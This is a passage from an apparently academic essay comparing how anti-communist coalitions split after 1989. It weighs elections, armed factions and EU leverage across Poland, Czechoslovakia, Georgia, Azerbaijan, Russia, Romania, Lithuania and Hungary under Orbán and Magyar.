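*Fresh carnations or all thorn, no rose* (Rivera and Gleditsch 2013, also cited as Celestino and Gleditsch) analysed, across many countries, how violent and nonviolent protest affect whether autocracies survive and what replaces them. It found that nonviolent protest substantially raised the likelihood of a transition to democracy, especially in a favourable international environment. Violent action was less effective at bringing autocracies down, and when one did fall, violence made a new autocracy relatively more likely to follow.

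*The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) examines how long new democracies last. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, it follows 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006. It mainly uses survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a democracy will break down in a given year if it has lasted until then. Unarmed resistance during the transition cut that risk by more than half. The median democracy lasted 47 years after an unarmed campaign and 5 years after an armed one.

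The reduction in risk is more informative than the two medians. A democracy founded in 1989 was only seventeen years old when the data ended, so the figure of 47 depends heavily on a few older countries. Very few democracies come out of armed campaigns. *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy* (Bethke and Pinckney, 2019), a later study with similar data, covers 101 democracies founded between 1945 and 2006. Only four followed armed campaigns, 41 followed unarmed campaigns, and 56 had no campaign, usually because the old elite had opened the system itself.

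Bethke and Pinckney used an index that scores democracy from 0 to 1. A year before the transition, countries with and without unarmed campaigns both averaged about 0.32. A year after it, countries with unarmed campaigns averaged 0.65 and the others 0.51, and a substantial gap remained five years later. Most of the difference came from freedom of expression and freedom of association. Elections were also somewhat better, though not reliably, and the right to vote hardly differed.

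The closest measure these studies have of what happened to former allies is freedom of association, which covers how easily parties can form and operate. A government that banned a successor party would lower its country's score. Bethke and Pinckney suggest that unarmed movements train people in compromise and attract people who already favour it. Their example is the daily meetings in Prague in 1989, where Havel and his colleagues made decisions only when every group agreed. These habits didn't last long in Civic Forum, as the contest between Klaus and Palouš showed, but they may still have influenced how the losers left.

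The main weakness of all this research is that unarmed campaigns may occur where democracy was already more likely. Mass protest and free elections are both more likely in a rich, urban country with democratic neighbours. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) also argue that movements choose between violence and nonviolence based on their expected prospects, so a large movement may prefer peaceful protest because it already has the numbers to win. *Conquering and coercing* (2019) lists further doubts about the data and measurements, and cites studies in which violent protest also led to democracy.

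Researchers have tried to correct for this in two ways. First, Bayer and his colleagues, like Bethke and Pinckney, matched countries that had unarmed campaigns with similar countries that did not. Bethke and Pinckney matched them on income, urbanisation, past instability, earlier military rule and the share of democracies in the region. Second, they compared improvements rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. With the raw averages, the calculation is

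(0.65 − 0.32) − (0.51 − 0.32) = 0.14

If a country has always had a livelier civil society, its score before the transition should already include that advantage, so the subtraction removes it.

The method cannot control for something that changed just as the protests began. In Eastern Europe, Soviet policy changed at that time, and this could have made both the crowds and the good elections possible. Matching on democratic neighbours helps only a little, because the neighbours were changing too in 1989. The countries are also not really separate tests, since the same event affected all of them within months.

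These studies measure elections, freedoms and the survival of democracy, so even a perfect estimate would not capture purges. A country could do well on all three measures after its new rulers jailed one former ally. The samples of Bayer and of Bethke and their co-authors also contain only countries that became democracies, which leaves out any country where the victors of a revolution destroyed each other before holding a free election. Rivera and Gleditsch include transitions to new autocracies, but they do not record what the new rulers did to their partners.

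Cases that went wrong after unarmed uprisings are more helpful here. In *When Civil Resistance Succeeds*, Pinckney (2018) used interviews and statistics on 78 transitions begun by unarmed resistance between 1945 and 2011 to study why only some nonviolent revolutions produce lasting democracy. ICNC (2021), which builds on his work, identifies continued public mobilisation that strengthens new institutions as crucial. An article about Pinckney's study in Waging Nonviolence (2018) contrasts Egypt, where the army took power in 2013, with Burkina Faso, where crowds defeated a similar coup in 2015. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* puts more weight on the soldiers and finds that the long-term results of such revolts are mixed, partly because they depend so much on what the military does.

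The Philippines had a movement much like those of 1989, except that its winning coalition included soldiers. Mass protests brought down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 with the help of soldiers who had changed sides. They still had their weapons when they fell out with the new government. Bethke and Pinckney count the country as a success for unarmed resistance, and its democracy did survive, but they also record that the movement's former military allies tried several times to overthrow it.

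## How much did outside powers restrain the rivals?

None of the fronts had its own soldiers when it split, but a foreign government could have lent troops to one side, roughly as the Soviet Union had done for the communists in the coalitions after 1945. In 1990 Soviet troops were still in the region, and Western governments could offer credit, access to their markets and membership in their organizations. Both the Soviet Union and the West affected how communism fell, but it is harder to tell whether either affected how Wałęsa treated Mazowiecki or how Klaus treated Dienstbier.

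### The Soviet Union stays out

Gorbachev did not plan from the start to give up the region. He later claimed to have told the East European governments in 1985 that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them, but Kramer found no evidence of this in the declassified records. In April 1985 Gorbachev insisted on extending the Warsaw Pact for another thirty years. In June 1986 he told the Politburo, with some pride, that no socialist country had ever returned to the old order. Even after the Politburo ruled out intervention in 1989, it kept the decision from the East European communists because it feared demoralising them.

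Moscow could still have abandoned its restraint. Lévesque (1997), in *The Enigma of 1989*, notes that the Soviet communists still ruled every republic and that their army was firmly in place in Eastern Europe. He interviewed several of Gorbachev's advisers and General Jaruzelski, and he argues that Gorbachev wanted to end the division of Europe gradually, with reform communists in charge of more democratic states. Sending in troops would have wrecked that plan. On this account, another leader might have reversed the policy, and nobody in Warsaw or Prague could be sure in 1990 how long Gorbachev would last.

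Asmus, Brown and Crane's RAND study for the US Defense Department, *Soviet Foreign Policy and the Revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe*, calls Western influence "slight" compared with Gorbachev's. Communist hard-liners lost heart once they realised that Moscow would not save them. Soviet restraint affected the opposition fronts less directly. Without Soviet protection the communists were no longer dangerous, so the allies had less reason to stay together. Solidarity's leaders still feared a crackdown in the summer of 1989, but by the following spring Wałęsa could attack the government without much risk of bringing the communists back. Soviet restraint probably did as much to cause the splits as to keep them peaceful.

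It also left every faction without a foreign army to call on, though this may have mattered little. These movements were so patriotic that a leader who asked Moscow for help against his former allies would have ruined himself. Communist generals were more likely to use a quarrel among the victors as an excuse to return to power, but they had little hope of succeeding without Soviet backing.

### What the West offered, and when

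Vachudova (2001), in *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States*, distinguishes two ways the European Union (until November 1993, the European Community) can influence a country that wants to join. Passive leverage is the attraction of membership, which may lead a government to copy European rules before anyone asks it to. Active leverage is deliberate pressure, in which the EU sets conditions, checks whether a government has met them and makes it wait if it has not.

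In her account, the EU has so much leverage because membership brings large benefits and has demanding requirements. East European firms needed to sell to Western Europe, but the trade treaties known as the Europe Agreements protected powerful Western producers. East European politicians learned from negotiating these treaties that only members had a say in the rules. A country that stayed outside while its neighbours joined would also lose investment and aid to them. In the model of the losing party's choice, such losses are part of c, the cost of fighting. A winner who jailed his rivals would also bear them.

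The dates are awkward for anyone who credits the West with the gentle break-ups.

| Date | In the region | Western institutions |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Mazowiecki's supporters leave Wałęsa's committee and found ROAD | |
| November 1990 | First round of Poland's presidential election | Hungary joins the Council of Europe |
| February 1991 | Civic Forum divides | Czechoslovakia joins the Council of Europe |
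| April 1991 | Mečiar loses the premiership and founds his own party | |
| October 1991 | Solidarity's heirs run separately in Poland, as do the factions of the Union of Democratic Forces in Bulgaria | |
| November 1991 | | Poland joins the Council of Europe |
| December 1991 | | Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia sign Europe Agreements |
| June 1993 | | The Copenhagen summit sets general conditions for EU membership |
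| 1995–97 | Mečiar governs Slovakia | The EU sends Slovakia formal protests |
| 1997 | | The EU leaves Slovakia out of the first round of accession talks |
| 1998 | Mečiar loses power | Talks begin with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, among others |

Every front had split before the first Europe Agreement, and more than a year and a half before the EU set the Copenhagen criteria. These criteria required a working market economy and stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. The EU did not start assessing candidates against them until later.

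The Council of Europe, an organisation concerned mainly with democracy and human rights, was already admitting new members. Czechoslovakia joined two days before Civic Forum voted to divide, and Poland joined a month after its first fully free parliamentary election. Poland was also using credit from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to carry out its market reform. Vachudova found that even nationalist governments gave way when Council membership or an IMF or World Bank loan was immediately at stake, though only in superficial, short-term ways. Some Western incentives in 1990 and 1991 were therefore quite concrete, but they could lose their force once the reward was granted. When Hungary tried to keep Slovakia out of the Council, Western governments preferred to let Slovakia in, which Vachudova says ended the Council's leverage there.

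Vachudova calls the EU's role "marginal" from 1989 to 1994. In Poland, Hungary and the Czech lands, the people who took power came from a strong anti-communist opposition and already saw Western democracy as their model. The hope of membership gave them another reason to do what they already intended, and helped them justify the hardship to voters. They pleaded with Brussels for a list of conditions, while the nationalist governments further east complained of interference. She doubts that wealth or distance explains the difference. Poland was poorer in 1989 than Bulgaria or Slovakia, and Slovakia was as near to Western markets as its neighbours.

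She was explaining reform and the treatment of minorities, not how former allies treated each other, but her argument makes it harder to tell whether outside powers restrained the rivals. If the politicians who most wanted to join the West were also the least inclined to jail anyone, their behaviour would look the same whether or not the West was restraining them.

There is little evidence that party leaders weighed Western reactions when they dealt with each other in 1990 and 1991. Mazowiecki's campaign broadcasts with the axe suggest that his team thought voters feared isolation from western Europe. In Hungary, Antall's government changed course under Western pressure, but that concerned its campaign for ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, not its treatment of rivals. Kwaśniewski's hope that a Solidarity partner would reassure the West dates from 1993. None of this shows a leader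 sparing a rival for fear of losing Western support. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a deterrent effect, since leaders may not have discussed arrests they knew the West would not accept, but they would also have left little evidence if they never needed deterring.

The timing is less of a problem for a looser kind of Western influence. Levitsky and Way's *International Linkage and Democratization* distinguishes "leverage", a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, from "linkage", the density of its ties to the West through trade, politics, organisations and personal contacts. It finds that diplomatic pressure and conditions alone were rarely enough to democratise the autocracies that survived the Cold War, and that linkage contributed more consistently.

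Linkage, meaning a country's ties to the West, can restrain rivals without a treaty. Solidarity's leaders had spent the 1980s in touch with foreign trade unions, journalists and exile groups, so if Wałęsa had been arrested in 1990, the news would have reached Western newspapers within hours. *Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide* (2007) rates both linkage and leverage (vulnerability to Western pressure) as high in Central and Southeastern Europe and weaker in the former Soviet Union, where there was no comparable prospect of joining the EU. This explanation fits the Central European cases, but those countries had such similar ties that it would fit almost any outcome among them. Testing it requires a comparison with countries where the ties were weak.

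The hope of joining the EU may have restrained politicians even before the conditions for membership existed. A politician who believed in 1990 that his country would join within ten years had something to lose by a purge. But nobody had promised him membership, and the EU did not commit to an eastern enlargement until 1993. The prospect of membership is a plausible reason why nobody in Warsaw or Prague was tempted to purge rivals later in the decade, but a weak explanation for the lack of purges when the coalitions split.

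### Slovakia under Mečiar

Slovakia is a better test, because the EU set explicit conditions and the government resisted them. Mečiar, who had broken with Public Against Violence in 1991, won the 1994 election and governed for four years. Vachudova thinks Slovakia would almost certainly have gained a place in NATO and in the first EU accession talks if its government had behaved well politically.

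The EU's main instrument was the démarche, a formal diplomatic protest that all member governments had to approve. The EU sent démarches to Slovakia in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Mečiar's government tried to present the early ones as general approval or dismiss them as attacks on the nation. As the European Commission learned more about Slovak politics, the protests became more specific and harder to explain away.

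Outside protests did not end what Vachudova describes as the Slovak government's chauvinist and corrupt practices. But she credits them with deterring it from a few "anti-democratic excesses", including the expulsion of an elected party from parliament. The party was probably the Democratic Union, which politicians who had left Mečiar's own movement had helped to found. Expelling it would have come very close to a purge of former allies, closer than anything that happened in Poland or the Czech lands. If the protests did prevent it, this is the best evidence from the region that an outside power protected a faction from its former leader. The evidence is not disinterested, though, because Vachudova's interviewees on the subject included Eduard Kukan, the Democratic Union's chairman, along with Commission and Slovak officials.

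The EU could have gone further by suspending its Europe Agreement with Slovakia, which depended on respect for democracy and minority rights. Suspension would have hurt exporters whose revenue the ruling elite relied on, but it would also have hurt Western firms, and the EU never considered it. Throughout the 1990s the EU promptly punished breaches of the trade provisions in its Europe Agreements, but never breaches of the political ones. Mečiar could see that violating the political provisions would bring a lighter penalty than the treaty implied.

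In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks, and NATO left it out of its expansion. Neither decision changed the government's policies. Mečiar lost power after the September 1998 election, in which the opposition promised to repair the country's standing in Europe. Vachudova concludes that active leverage worked through the voters and the opposition. By the election, the EU's complaints had made it difficult for Mečiar to claim that he was leading Slovakia into Europe, and Western advisers had coached opposition politicians on what a pro-European programme should contain.

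Slovaks also had their own reasons to remove Mečiar. Wilson Center's *Slovakia's Elections* describes how thirty-five voluntary organisations with little wish to enter politics founded OK '98, a campaign for free and fair elections, in February 1998. A restrictive law on foundations had helped push them into it, as had the government's obstruction of a 1997 referendum on NATO membership and the direct election of the president. The opposition parties meanwhile combined in the Slovak Democratic Coalition. The campaigners and parties might have defeated him without Brussels, though the referendum shows how closely domestic grievances were tied to the country's place in the West.

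Voters in new democracies often vote out whoever is in office, and the world economy may push any government towards reform. Vachudova considers both explanations and replies that the opposition would not have emphasised the EU so much if it had been irrelevant. She adds that the benefits of membership were already obvious to politicians in 1990, when Slovakia's moderates were weak and divided, so something must have changed before Mečiar's defeat. Her first reply shows only what opposition politicians thought would win votes. In the polls she cites, many Slovaks favoured EU membership but voted for the nationalists, and had very little idea what membership required. Haughton, who examines the EU's influence on the region, warns that measuring its causal role poses serious methodological problems. The EU probably helped to defeat Mečiar, but nobody can say how much it helped.

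EU pressure could help only because Slovakia still held competitive elections, so in this case it depended on the first condition. The EU could make Mečiar less attractive to voters, but they had to remove him from office. If he had cancelled the election, the EU would have had little left except the trade suspension it had been unwilling to use.

### Law and Justice and Fidesz inside the EU

Once a country has joined the EU, the EU can no longer pressure it by delaying membership. Under the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, the EU can still suspend the voting rights of a member government that violates democratic standards, and it later also withheld money. Two parties descended from the oppositions of 1989 tested how effective these powers were.

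Law and Justice, which Jarosław Kaczyński and his twin brother founded in 2001, governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 and brought the courts under closer political control. The European Commission began the procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights in the EU and later withheld funds, but the government kept most of its changes. Law and Justice lost power after the 2023 election to a coalition led by Civic Platform, another party with roots in Solidarity.

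Fidesz went further and lasted longer. It returned to office in 2010 with more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it rewrite the constitution alone. According to a Reuters summary quoted in Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie* (2026), the government forced hundreds of judges into retirement under laws that the EU considered contrary to its rules, and from 2022 it often ruled by decree. The Nation's *Hungary's Rebirth* adds that Viktor Orbán, the party's leader, redrew electoral districts in its favour and stifled the independent press. Near the end of its time in power, Fidesz also set up a Sovereignty Protection Office. Its purpose was to intimidate non-governmental organisations, according to Carothers's *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026).

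EU membership did not stop any of this. The EU began to withhold billions from Hungary in 2021 over corruption and damage to democracy, but Fidesz won 54 per cent of the vote the next year. Still, by the test used for the fronts, Fidesz did not purge its former partners. The other Roundtable parties shrank or disappeared through their own defeats and quarrels. Fidesz also did not keep its most dangerous defector, Péter Magyar, off the ballot. Magyar was an insider until he turned against the government in early 2024, and he soon became the leader of a new party, Tisza.

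On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 38.6 per cent and 52 seats for Fidesz. Turnout was a record 79.56 per cent (Political Capital, *Hungarian Citizen Election Report*, 2026). International observers thought that voters had a genuine choice but that the ruling party's advantages had blurred the line between party and state (ODIHR, *Hungary's parliamentary elections*, 2026). Orbán conceded that evening and called Magyar to congratulate him (blue News, *Orban calls Magyar and congratulates him on his election victory*, 2026).

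As in Slovakia, outside pressure did not make the government change course, and voters eventually removed it. Carothers considers corruption a primary reason support for Fidesz collapsed. The frozen money may have added to the anger, and Magyar promised better relations with Brussels, but the EU had been withholding funds for about five years by the election. Orbán's quick concession fits the model of self-enforcing elections at least as well as it fits the anchor explanation. He told supporters that night that Fidesz would keep serving the country in opposition, and a party with more than a third of the vote has good reason to wait for the next election.

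How Magyar's government treats the losers may affect whether they would concede again. In May the EU announced it would release about $18.4 billion, partly in response to quick court reforms and anti-corruption measures. On 21 October police arrested György Matolcsy, who had run the central bank under Orbán, on suspicion of fraud and other abuses. Several other former officials were also in detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026) quotes Magyar as saying that he wants "a rule of law state", but also that he feels voters' impatience for results. By the end of November his government had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

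Prosecuting a minister for theft is not a purge, and sixteen years of patronage under Orbán have left plenty to investigate. But Magyar governs without coalition partners, has the same two-thirds majority that Orbán used, and has created an asset recovery office with wide powers. The EU could be useful here in a way that it was not in 1990. In August Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes involving EU money and does not take orders from national governments. If it handled the largest cases, the new government would not be deciding which of its defeated opponents to charge. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that the office cannot start work in Hungary until a prosecutor for the country has been appointed, which the Commission expects to happen in 2027.

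## What happened where former allies did fight?

Georgia, Azerbaijan and Russia also had broad movements against communist rule and held competitive elections. Within three years of the movements' victories, leaders who had been allies were using soldiers against each other. It is less clear whether former allies fought in Romania and Lithuania, but both cases help show which of the three conditions mattered.

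### Georgia, 1990–92

Georgia's nationalists split into two camps in May 1990, before the October parliamentary election. Zviad Gamsakhurdia, a literary scholar and former dissident, led one camp, which ran as Round Table–Free Georgia and won a majority. Others boycotted the vote. The CIA's *Political Legitimacy in Post-Gamsakhurdia Georgia* (1992) traces the movement that later overthrew Gamsakhurdia to this boycott. Rivals without seats in parliament opposed him with rallies and hunger strikes.

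In January 1991 Gamsakhurdia founded a National Guard and put Tengiz Kitovani, a sculptor and childhood friend, in command. In February the police arrested 56 members of the Mkhedrioni, Georgia's best-armed private militia. They included its leader, Jaba Ioseliani, a playwright and former bank robber. On 26 May Gamsakhurdia won the presidency with about 86 per cent of the vote. He could now appoint the prime minister, the chief prosecutor and the commander of the armed forces. According to the Library of Congress's history of Georgia, he apparently took the result as a mandate to run the country personally.

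Within three months Gamsakhurdia lost his two most important allies. Tengiz Sigua, the prime minister, resigned on 18 August in protest at Gamsakhurdia's autocratic style. The next day communist hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow. Gamsakhurdia expected them to succeed and ordered the National Guard to hand in its weapons and join the interior ministry's forces. He later claimed he had only wanted to protect the Guard from Moscow. Kitovani refused and led most of his men, about 15,000 by one estimate, out of Tbilisi. Sigua soon joined him.

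Their side demanded that Gamsakhurdia resign and call a new parliamentary election, but he refused. In September his police arrested Giorgi Chanturia, the leader of the National Democratic Party, whom the Soviet authorities had jailed along with Gamsakhurdia in 1989. By mid-November the police had also arrested the leader of the Monarchists and at least a dozen members of Chanturia's party, and parliament had suspended the law on political parties. Some of the prisoners may have committed crimes, since the city was full of barricades and guns. Even so, Gamsakhurdia's government carried out a purge, because it jailed several leaders of the national movement it came from, and it began jailing them before any rival had attacked it.

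On 22 December Kitovani's troops and the Mkhedrioni besieged Gamsakhurdia in the parliament building. He fled on 6 January 1992, after two weeks of fighting that wrecked the city centre. The toll is commonly given as 113 dead and about 700 injured, though the CIA reported several hundred dead. Sigua, Kitovani and Ioseliani took power as a Military Council. In March they brought in Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, who gradually pushed Kitovani and Ioseliani aside. Gamsakhurdia's supporters fought on in western Georgia until he died at the end of 1993.

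### Azerbaijan, 1992–93

Abulfaz Elchibey, a former dissident who led the Azerbaijani Popular Front, won a free presidential election in June 1992, while the country was at war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. One of his commanders was Surat Huseynov, a wool-processing factory director who had raised a militia with his own money. Panorama.am's *Ex-Interior Minister of Azerbaijan* (2013) reports that Huseynov became deputy prime minister that July, received the title of National Hero in September, and lost his post in February 1993 after defeats at the front.

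Huseynov left Baku for the north of the country, and Elchibey accused him of planning a coup. According to UCDP's *Azerbaijan*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts, the Popular Front's party also expelled him. But he kept the loyalty of the 709th Brigade, stationed in Ganja, the second-largest city. On 4 June 1993 Elchibey sent the army to disarm the brigade, but the attack failed. UCDP puts the death toll at around 70, while The Independent reported at the time that at least 60 people had died, most of them rebels.

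Huseynov then marched on Baku, and Elchibey fled to his home region. Heydar Aliyev, who had run Azerbaijan for the Soviet communists, became acting president and made Huseynov prime minister on 30 June. In a referendum on 29 August, only 2 per cent of voters expressed confidence in Elchibey, which is hard to believe given that he had won a free election fourteen months earlier. The Library of Congress's *The Coup of June 1993* notes that Aliyev could run for president that October only because an age limit had been dropped from the election law.

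Huseynov was a late and doubtful ally. The Independent called his side "old-guard communist rebels", and a former interior minister quoted by Panorama.am thought Aliyev had been behind the revolt from the start. Panorama.am is an Armenian outlet and had no reason to favour either man, but many others have suspected the same. If they are right, the old regime brought down the Popular Front as much as one of the Front's own members did.

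Human Rights Watch (1995) reports that Aliyev's government continued to intimidate opposition parties, especially the Popular Front. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan*, which covers 1993, accuses both Elchibey's government and Aliyev's of harassing their opponents with arrests, censorship and police beatings. Huseynov's victory did not last. Aliyev dismissed him in October 1994, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison, though he received a pardon in 2004.

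### Russia, 1993

In August 1991 Boris Yeltsin, Alexander Rutskoi and Ruslan Khasbulatov defended the Russian parliament building together against the coup in Moscow. Rutskoi, an air force officer, had just won the vice-presidency as Yeltsin's running mate. Khasbulatov, an economist, had been Yeltsin's deputy in parliament and succeeded him as its chairman. By the end of 1992 both men opposed Yeltsin's economic reform. They also disagreed with him about whether the president or parliament had final authority. Russia's constitution dated from 1978 and gave supreme authority to the Congress of People's Deputies, which voters had elected in March 1990, but voters had also elected Yeltsin directly in June 1991.

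They came close to settling the dispute with an election. In March 1993 Yeltsin and Khasbulatov jointly proposed early elections for the presidency and parliament. The deputies angrily rejected the idea, then fell 72 votes short of impeaching Yeltsin. In a referendum in April, 58.7 per cent of those who voted expressed confidence in him. Two-thirds also wanted an early parliamentary election, but that measure failed because the Constitutional Court had ruled that it needed the support of half of all registered voters.

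On 21 September Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree, which the constitution did not allow. The deputies stayed in their building and swore in Rutskoi as acting president. On 3 October their supporters broke through the police lines, seized the mayor's office and attacked the television centre. The next morning, army tanks shelled the parliament building. The official death toll was 147. Rutskoi and Khasbulatov went to prison, but the new parliament elected in December granted them an amnesty in February 1994, before any trial. In 1996, Rutskoi became governor of the Kursk region.

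Neither side had its own army when the quarrel began. Parliament had guards, some rifles and armed volunteers, including members of a far-right movement, but nothing like Kitovani's National Guard. Yeltsin won because regular troops obeyed him, after some hesitation by their commanders. Troops would probably not have done the same for Mazowiecki or Havel in 1990, and they might not have done it for Yeltsin if his opponents had stayed in the parliament building on 3 October. Their attack gave the generals a reason to treat enforcing his unconstitutional decree as a matter of public order. Keeping factions unarmed therefore does not fully protect the losers, because a president may still use the army against them.

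### Romania, 1990

Romania's National Salvation Front formed on 22 December 1989, the day Ceaușescu fled Bucharest. Ion Iliescu led the Front and ran it with other former communist officials. It also included dissidents such as Doina Cornea and the poet Ana Blandiana, whose reputations gave it credibility. *The Revolutions of 1989* (Mueller, Gehler and Suppan, 2015) groups Romania with Bulgaria among the countries where demonstrations led to a palace revolt.

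In January 1990 the Front decided to run in the election, although it had promised not to. Cornea and Blandiana left. Opposition parties protested in Bucharest on 28 January, and the next day about 5,000 coal miners arrived from the Jiu Valley to support the government. Miners came again in February. In May the Front won the election by a landslide, and Iliescu won the presidency with about 85 per cent of the vote.

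Protesters had been occupying University Square since April. The police cleared it on 13 June, riots followed, and Iliescu called for help. Over the next two days thousands of miners beat students and passers-by and wrecked the offices of the two main opposition parties, the Peasants' Party and the Liberals. The official toll was six dead, while opposition newspapers claimed more than a hundred. At least 746 people were injured. Marian Munteanu, a student leader, was among those beaten by the miners and then jailed.

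Supporters of an elected government committed this political violence, but only part of it was between former allies. The Peasants' Party and the Liberals had never joined the Front, though they had briefly shared a provisional council with it. Many of the students had demonstrated against Ceaușescu in December alongside people who later voted for Iliescu. Cornea and Blandiana, whose departure was the real split in the Front, stayed free and kept criticising the government. Romania therefore falls between the peaceful and the violent cases.

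In September 1991 miners returned to Bucharest to protest against low wages and high prices, and demanded that both Iliescu and his prime minister, Petre Roman, resign. Four people died, and Roman left office. He accused Iliescu's circle of having encouraged the protest, but the miners had called for both men to go, so it is hard to say they were acting for either. The two were already rivals, and in 1992 they split the Front into two parties, both of which contested the election that autumn.

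### Lithuania, 1992–93

Sąjūdis, Lithuania's independence movement, won the election of February 1990 and declared independence on 11 March. Soviet troops were still in the country, so supporters formed volunteer units to guard public buildings. The government made them an official force in January 1991, a few days after Soviet soldiers killed civilians in Vilnius. Many volunteers bought their own weapons and kept them at home.

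In the autumn of 1992 Sąjūdis lost the parliamentary election to the Democratic Labour Party, the former Lithuanian communists. The former communists had broken with Moscow in December 1989 and supported independence, so they were allies of a sort, though they had never been part of Sąjūdis. *Litwa 1993*, a Polish study of the following year, finds that the defeat completed the break-up of Sąjūdis and hastened the formation of separate centre-right parties. It also finds that the opposition in parliament could still block the government effectively.

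On 31 July 1993 Jonas Maskvytis, a volunteer officer facing arrest after a shooting, went into the woods near Kaunas with three men and his own guns. At first this was a police matter. The last Russian troops left on 31 August, and on 14 September the government ordered the volunteers' weapons into depots. A company commander and his men then joined Maskvytis, bringing the number of mutineers to about 150. They demanded political and social changes and claimed that the army supported them.

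The army's staff told the volunteers to surrender their weapons or face the consequences, but the government negotiated. On 22 September a parliamentary commission visited the camp and promised that nobody would face prosecution for the mutiny itself. The volunteers returned, although they briefly seized their force's headquarters in Kaunas and disarmed the local commander, Juras Abromavičius. The defence minister resigned a month later.

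Two bombings followed the mutiny. In November 1994 a bomb damaged a railway bridge on the line to the Russian region of Kaliningrad. In January 1997 a car bomb killed Abromavičius, who was by then investigating both the mutiny and the bridge bombing for the state security service. No court has convicted anyone of either crime. *Civilian control or civil war?*, a commentary in The Baltic Times, blames paramilitaries with links to the right. It adds that Algirdas Brazauskas, the ex-communist president, kept quiet about them because he thought silence would best help competing parties grow. Others blame Russian intelligence. If the commentary is right, Lithuania's settlement was less clean than it looked in September 1993, though Abromavičius's murder was still not an act of the government against its rivals.

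### Which condition separates the cases?

The table compares the five countries with Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Prospect" means the chance of joining the EU as politicians could have seen it at the time.

| Country | Competitive elections before or during the conflict | Armed faction | Prospect of membership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1989 (partly free), 1990 | None | Hoped for, not promised | No purge |
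| Czechoslovakia | 1990, 1992 | None | Hoped for, not promised | No purge |
| Lithuania | 1990, 1992, 1993 | About 150 mutineers | Hoped for, more distant | Negotiated end, no purge |
| Romania | 1990 | None, but miners acted for the government | Hoped for, doubtful | At least 6 dead; dissidents who left the Front stayed free |
| Russia | 1990, 1991 | Parliament's guards and volunteers | None | 147 dead; losing leaders in prison for months |
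| Azerbaijan | 1992 | Huseynov's brigade | None | 60–70 dead in Ganja; president overthrown |
| Georgia | 1990, 1991 | Most of the National Guard, and the Mkhedrioni | None | At least 113 dead; president in exile; civil war until 1993 |

Elections cannot be enough to keep former allies from fighting, because all seven countries held them. The winners in Georgia had one of the largest mandates in the region, which may have made matters worse, since a president with 86 per cent of the vote could easily think he did not need rivals.

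The election model, however, depends on the loser's chances in the next election, not on a past one. Those chances differed more between countries than the table suggests. Czechoslovakia's first free parliament had a term of only two years, and Polish parties faced a new parliamentary election less than a year after Wałęsa became president. When Gamsakhurdia's opponents asked for an early election, he declared a state of emergency. In Russia, parliament's term ran until 1995 and the president's until 1996, and the deputies had refused to shorten either. An election due soon, on a date the winner cannot easily move, may restrain rivals better than one already held. Huseynov is an exception, because he had no party of his own to lead into an election and probably would not have waited for one.

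At first sight, the prospect of membership fits the outcomes best. Nobody purged former allies in the three countries with a reasonable hope of joining, the three with no hope had the worst violence, and Romania was in between on both counts. Having an armed faction fits slightly less well, because Lithuania avoided a fight despite having one, and Russia had a fight even though its armed faction was weak.

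The countries that hoped for membership were also closer to Western Europe and at peace, so this doesn't show that the hope of membership kept former allies from fighting. In Romania, the West punished the violence only afterwards, when the main donor countries left the country out of an aid programme in July 1990.

There is some direct evidence that outside opinion mattered in the violent cases. When Kitovani returned to Tbilisi in December 1991, he said he had waited for the world to make up its mind about Gamsakhurdia's dictatorship. Eight days earlier, James Baker, the American secretary of state, had named Georgia as a country whose authoritarian government did not deserve Western support. Baker had not called for anyone to shell the parliament, but Kitovani could reasonably think that few Western governments would defend Gamsakhurdia. The CIA also thought that the Military Council chose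 Shevardnadze to end Georgia's isolation. Western opinion thus seems to have affected when the rebels attacked and whom they put in charge, but it did not prevent the attack.

The nearest foreign army helped the rivals fight instead of restraining them. Soviet officers in Georgia sold weapons to both sides during the fighting, at a reported $200 to $300 for an assault rifle and $5,000 to $8,000 for an armoured vehicle. Sufian Bepayev, the deputy commander of the Soviet forces in the region, later wrote that his troops had helped the rebels from 28 December and that Gamsakhurdia would otherwise have won. According to most accounts, Russia also supported Huseynov in Azerbaijan.

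Mongolia had no armed faction and no prospect of joining the EU, which was not clearly true of any of the seven countries. Civilresistance.info includes its 1990 movement among the "velvet revolutions". Its democratic parties won power together in 1996, went through four prime ministers in four years, and lost to the former communists in 2000 without having purged each other. A possible exception is the 1998 murder of Sanjaasürengiin Zorig, a leader of the 1990 protests and a candidate for prime minister, which Mongolians still argue about. Mongolia's politicians behaved much like Poland's without the prospect of EU membership, though the country depended heavily on foreign aid and so was not free of outside influence.

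### War, collapsing states and strong presidents

Seven or eight countries are too few for a statistical test to show which conditions mattered, because the conditions tend to occur together. Georgia, Azerbaijan and Russia were all former Soviet republics with powerful presidents and no prospect of EU membership, and the first two were at war. A single case can still refute a claim that one condition is always enough, and the order of events can show how a quarrel became violent.

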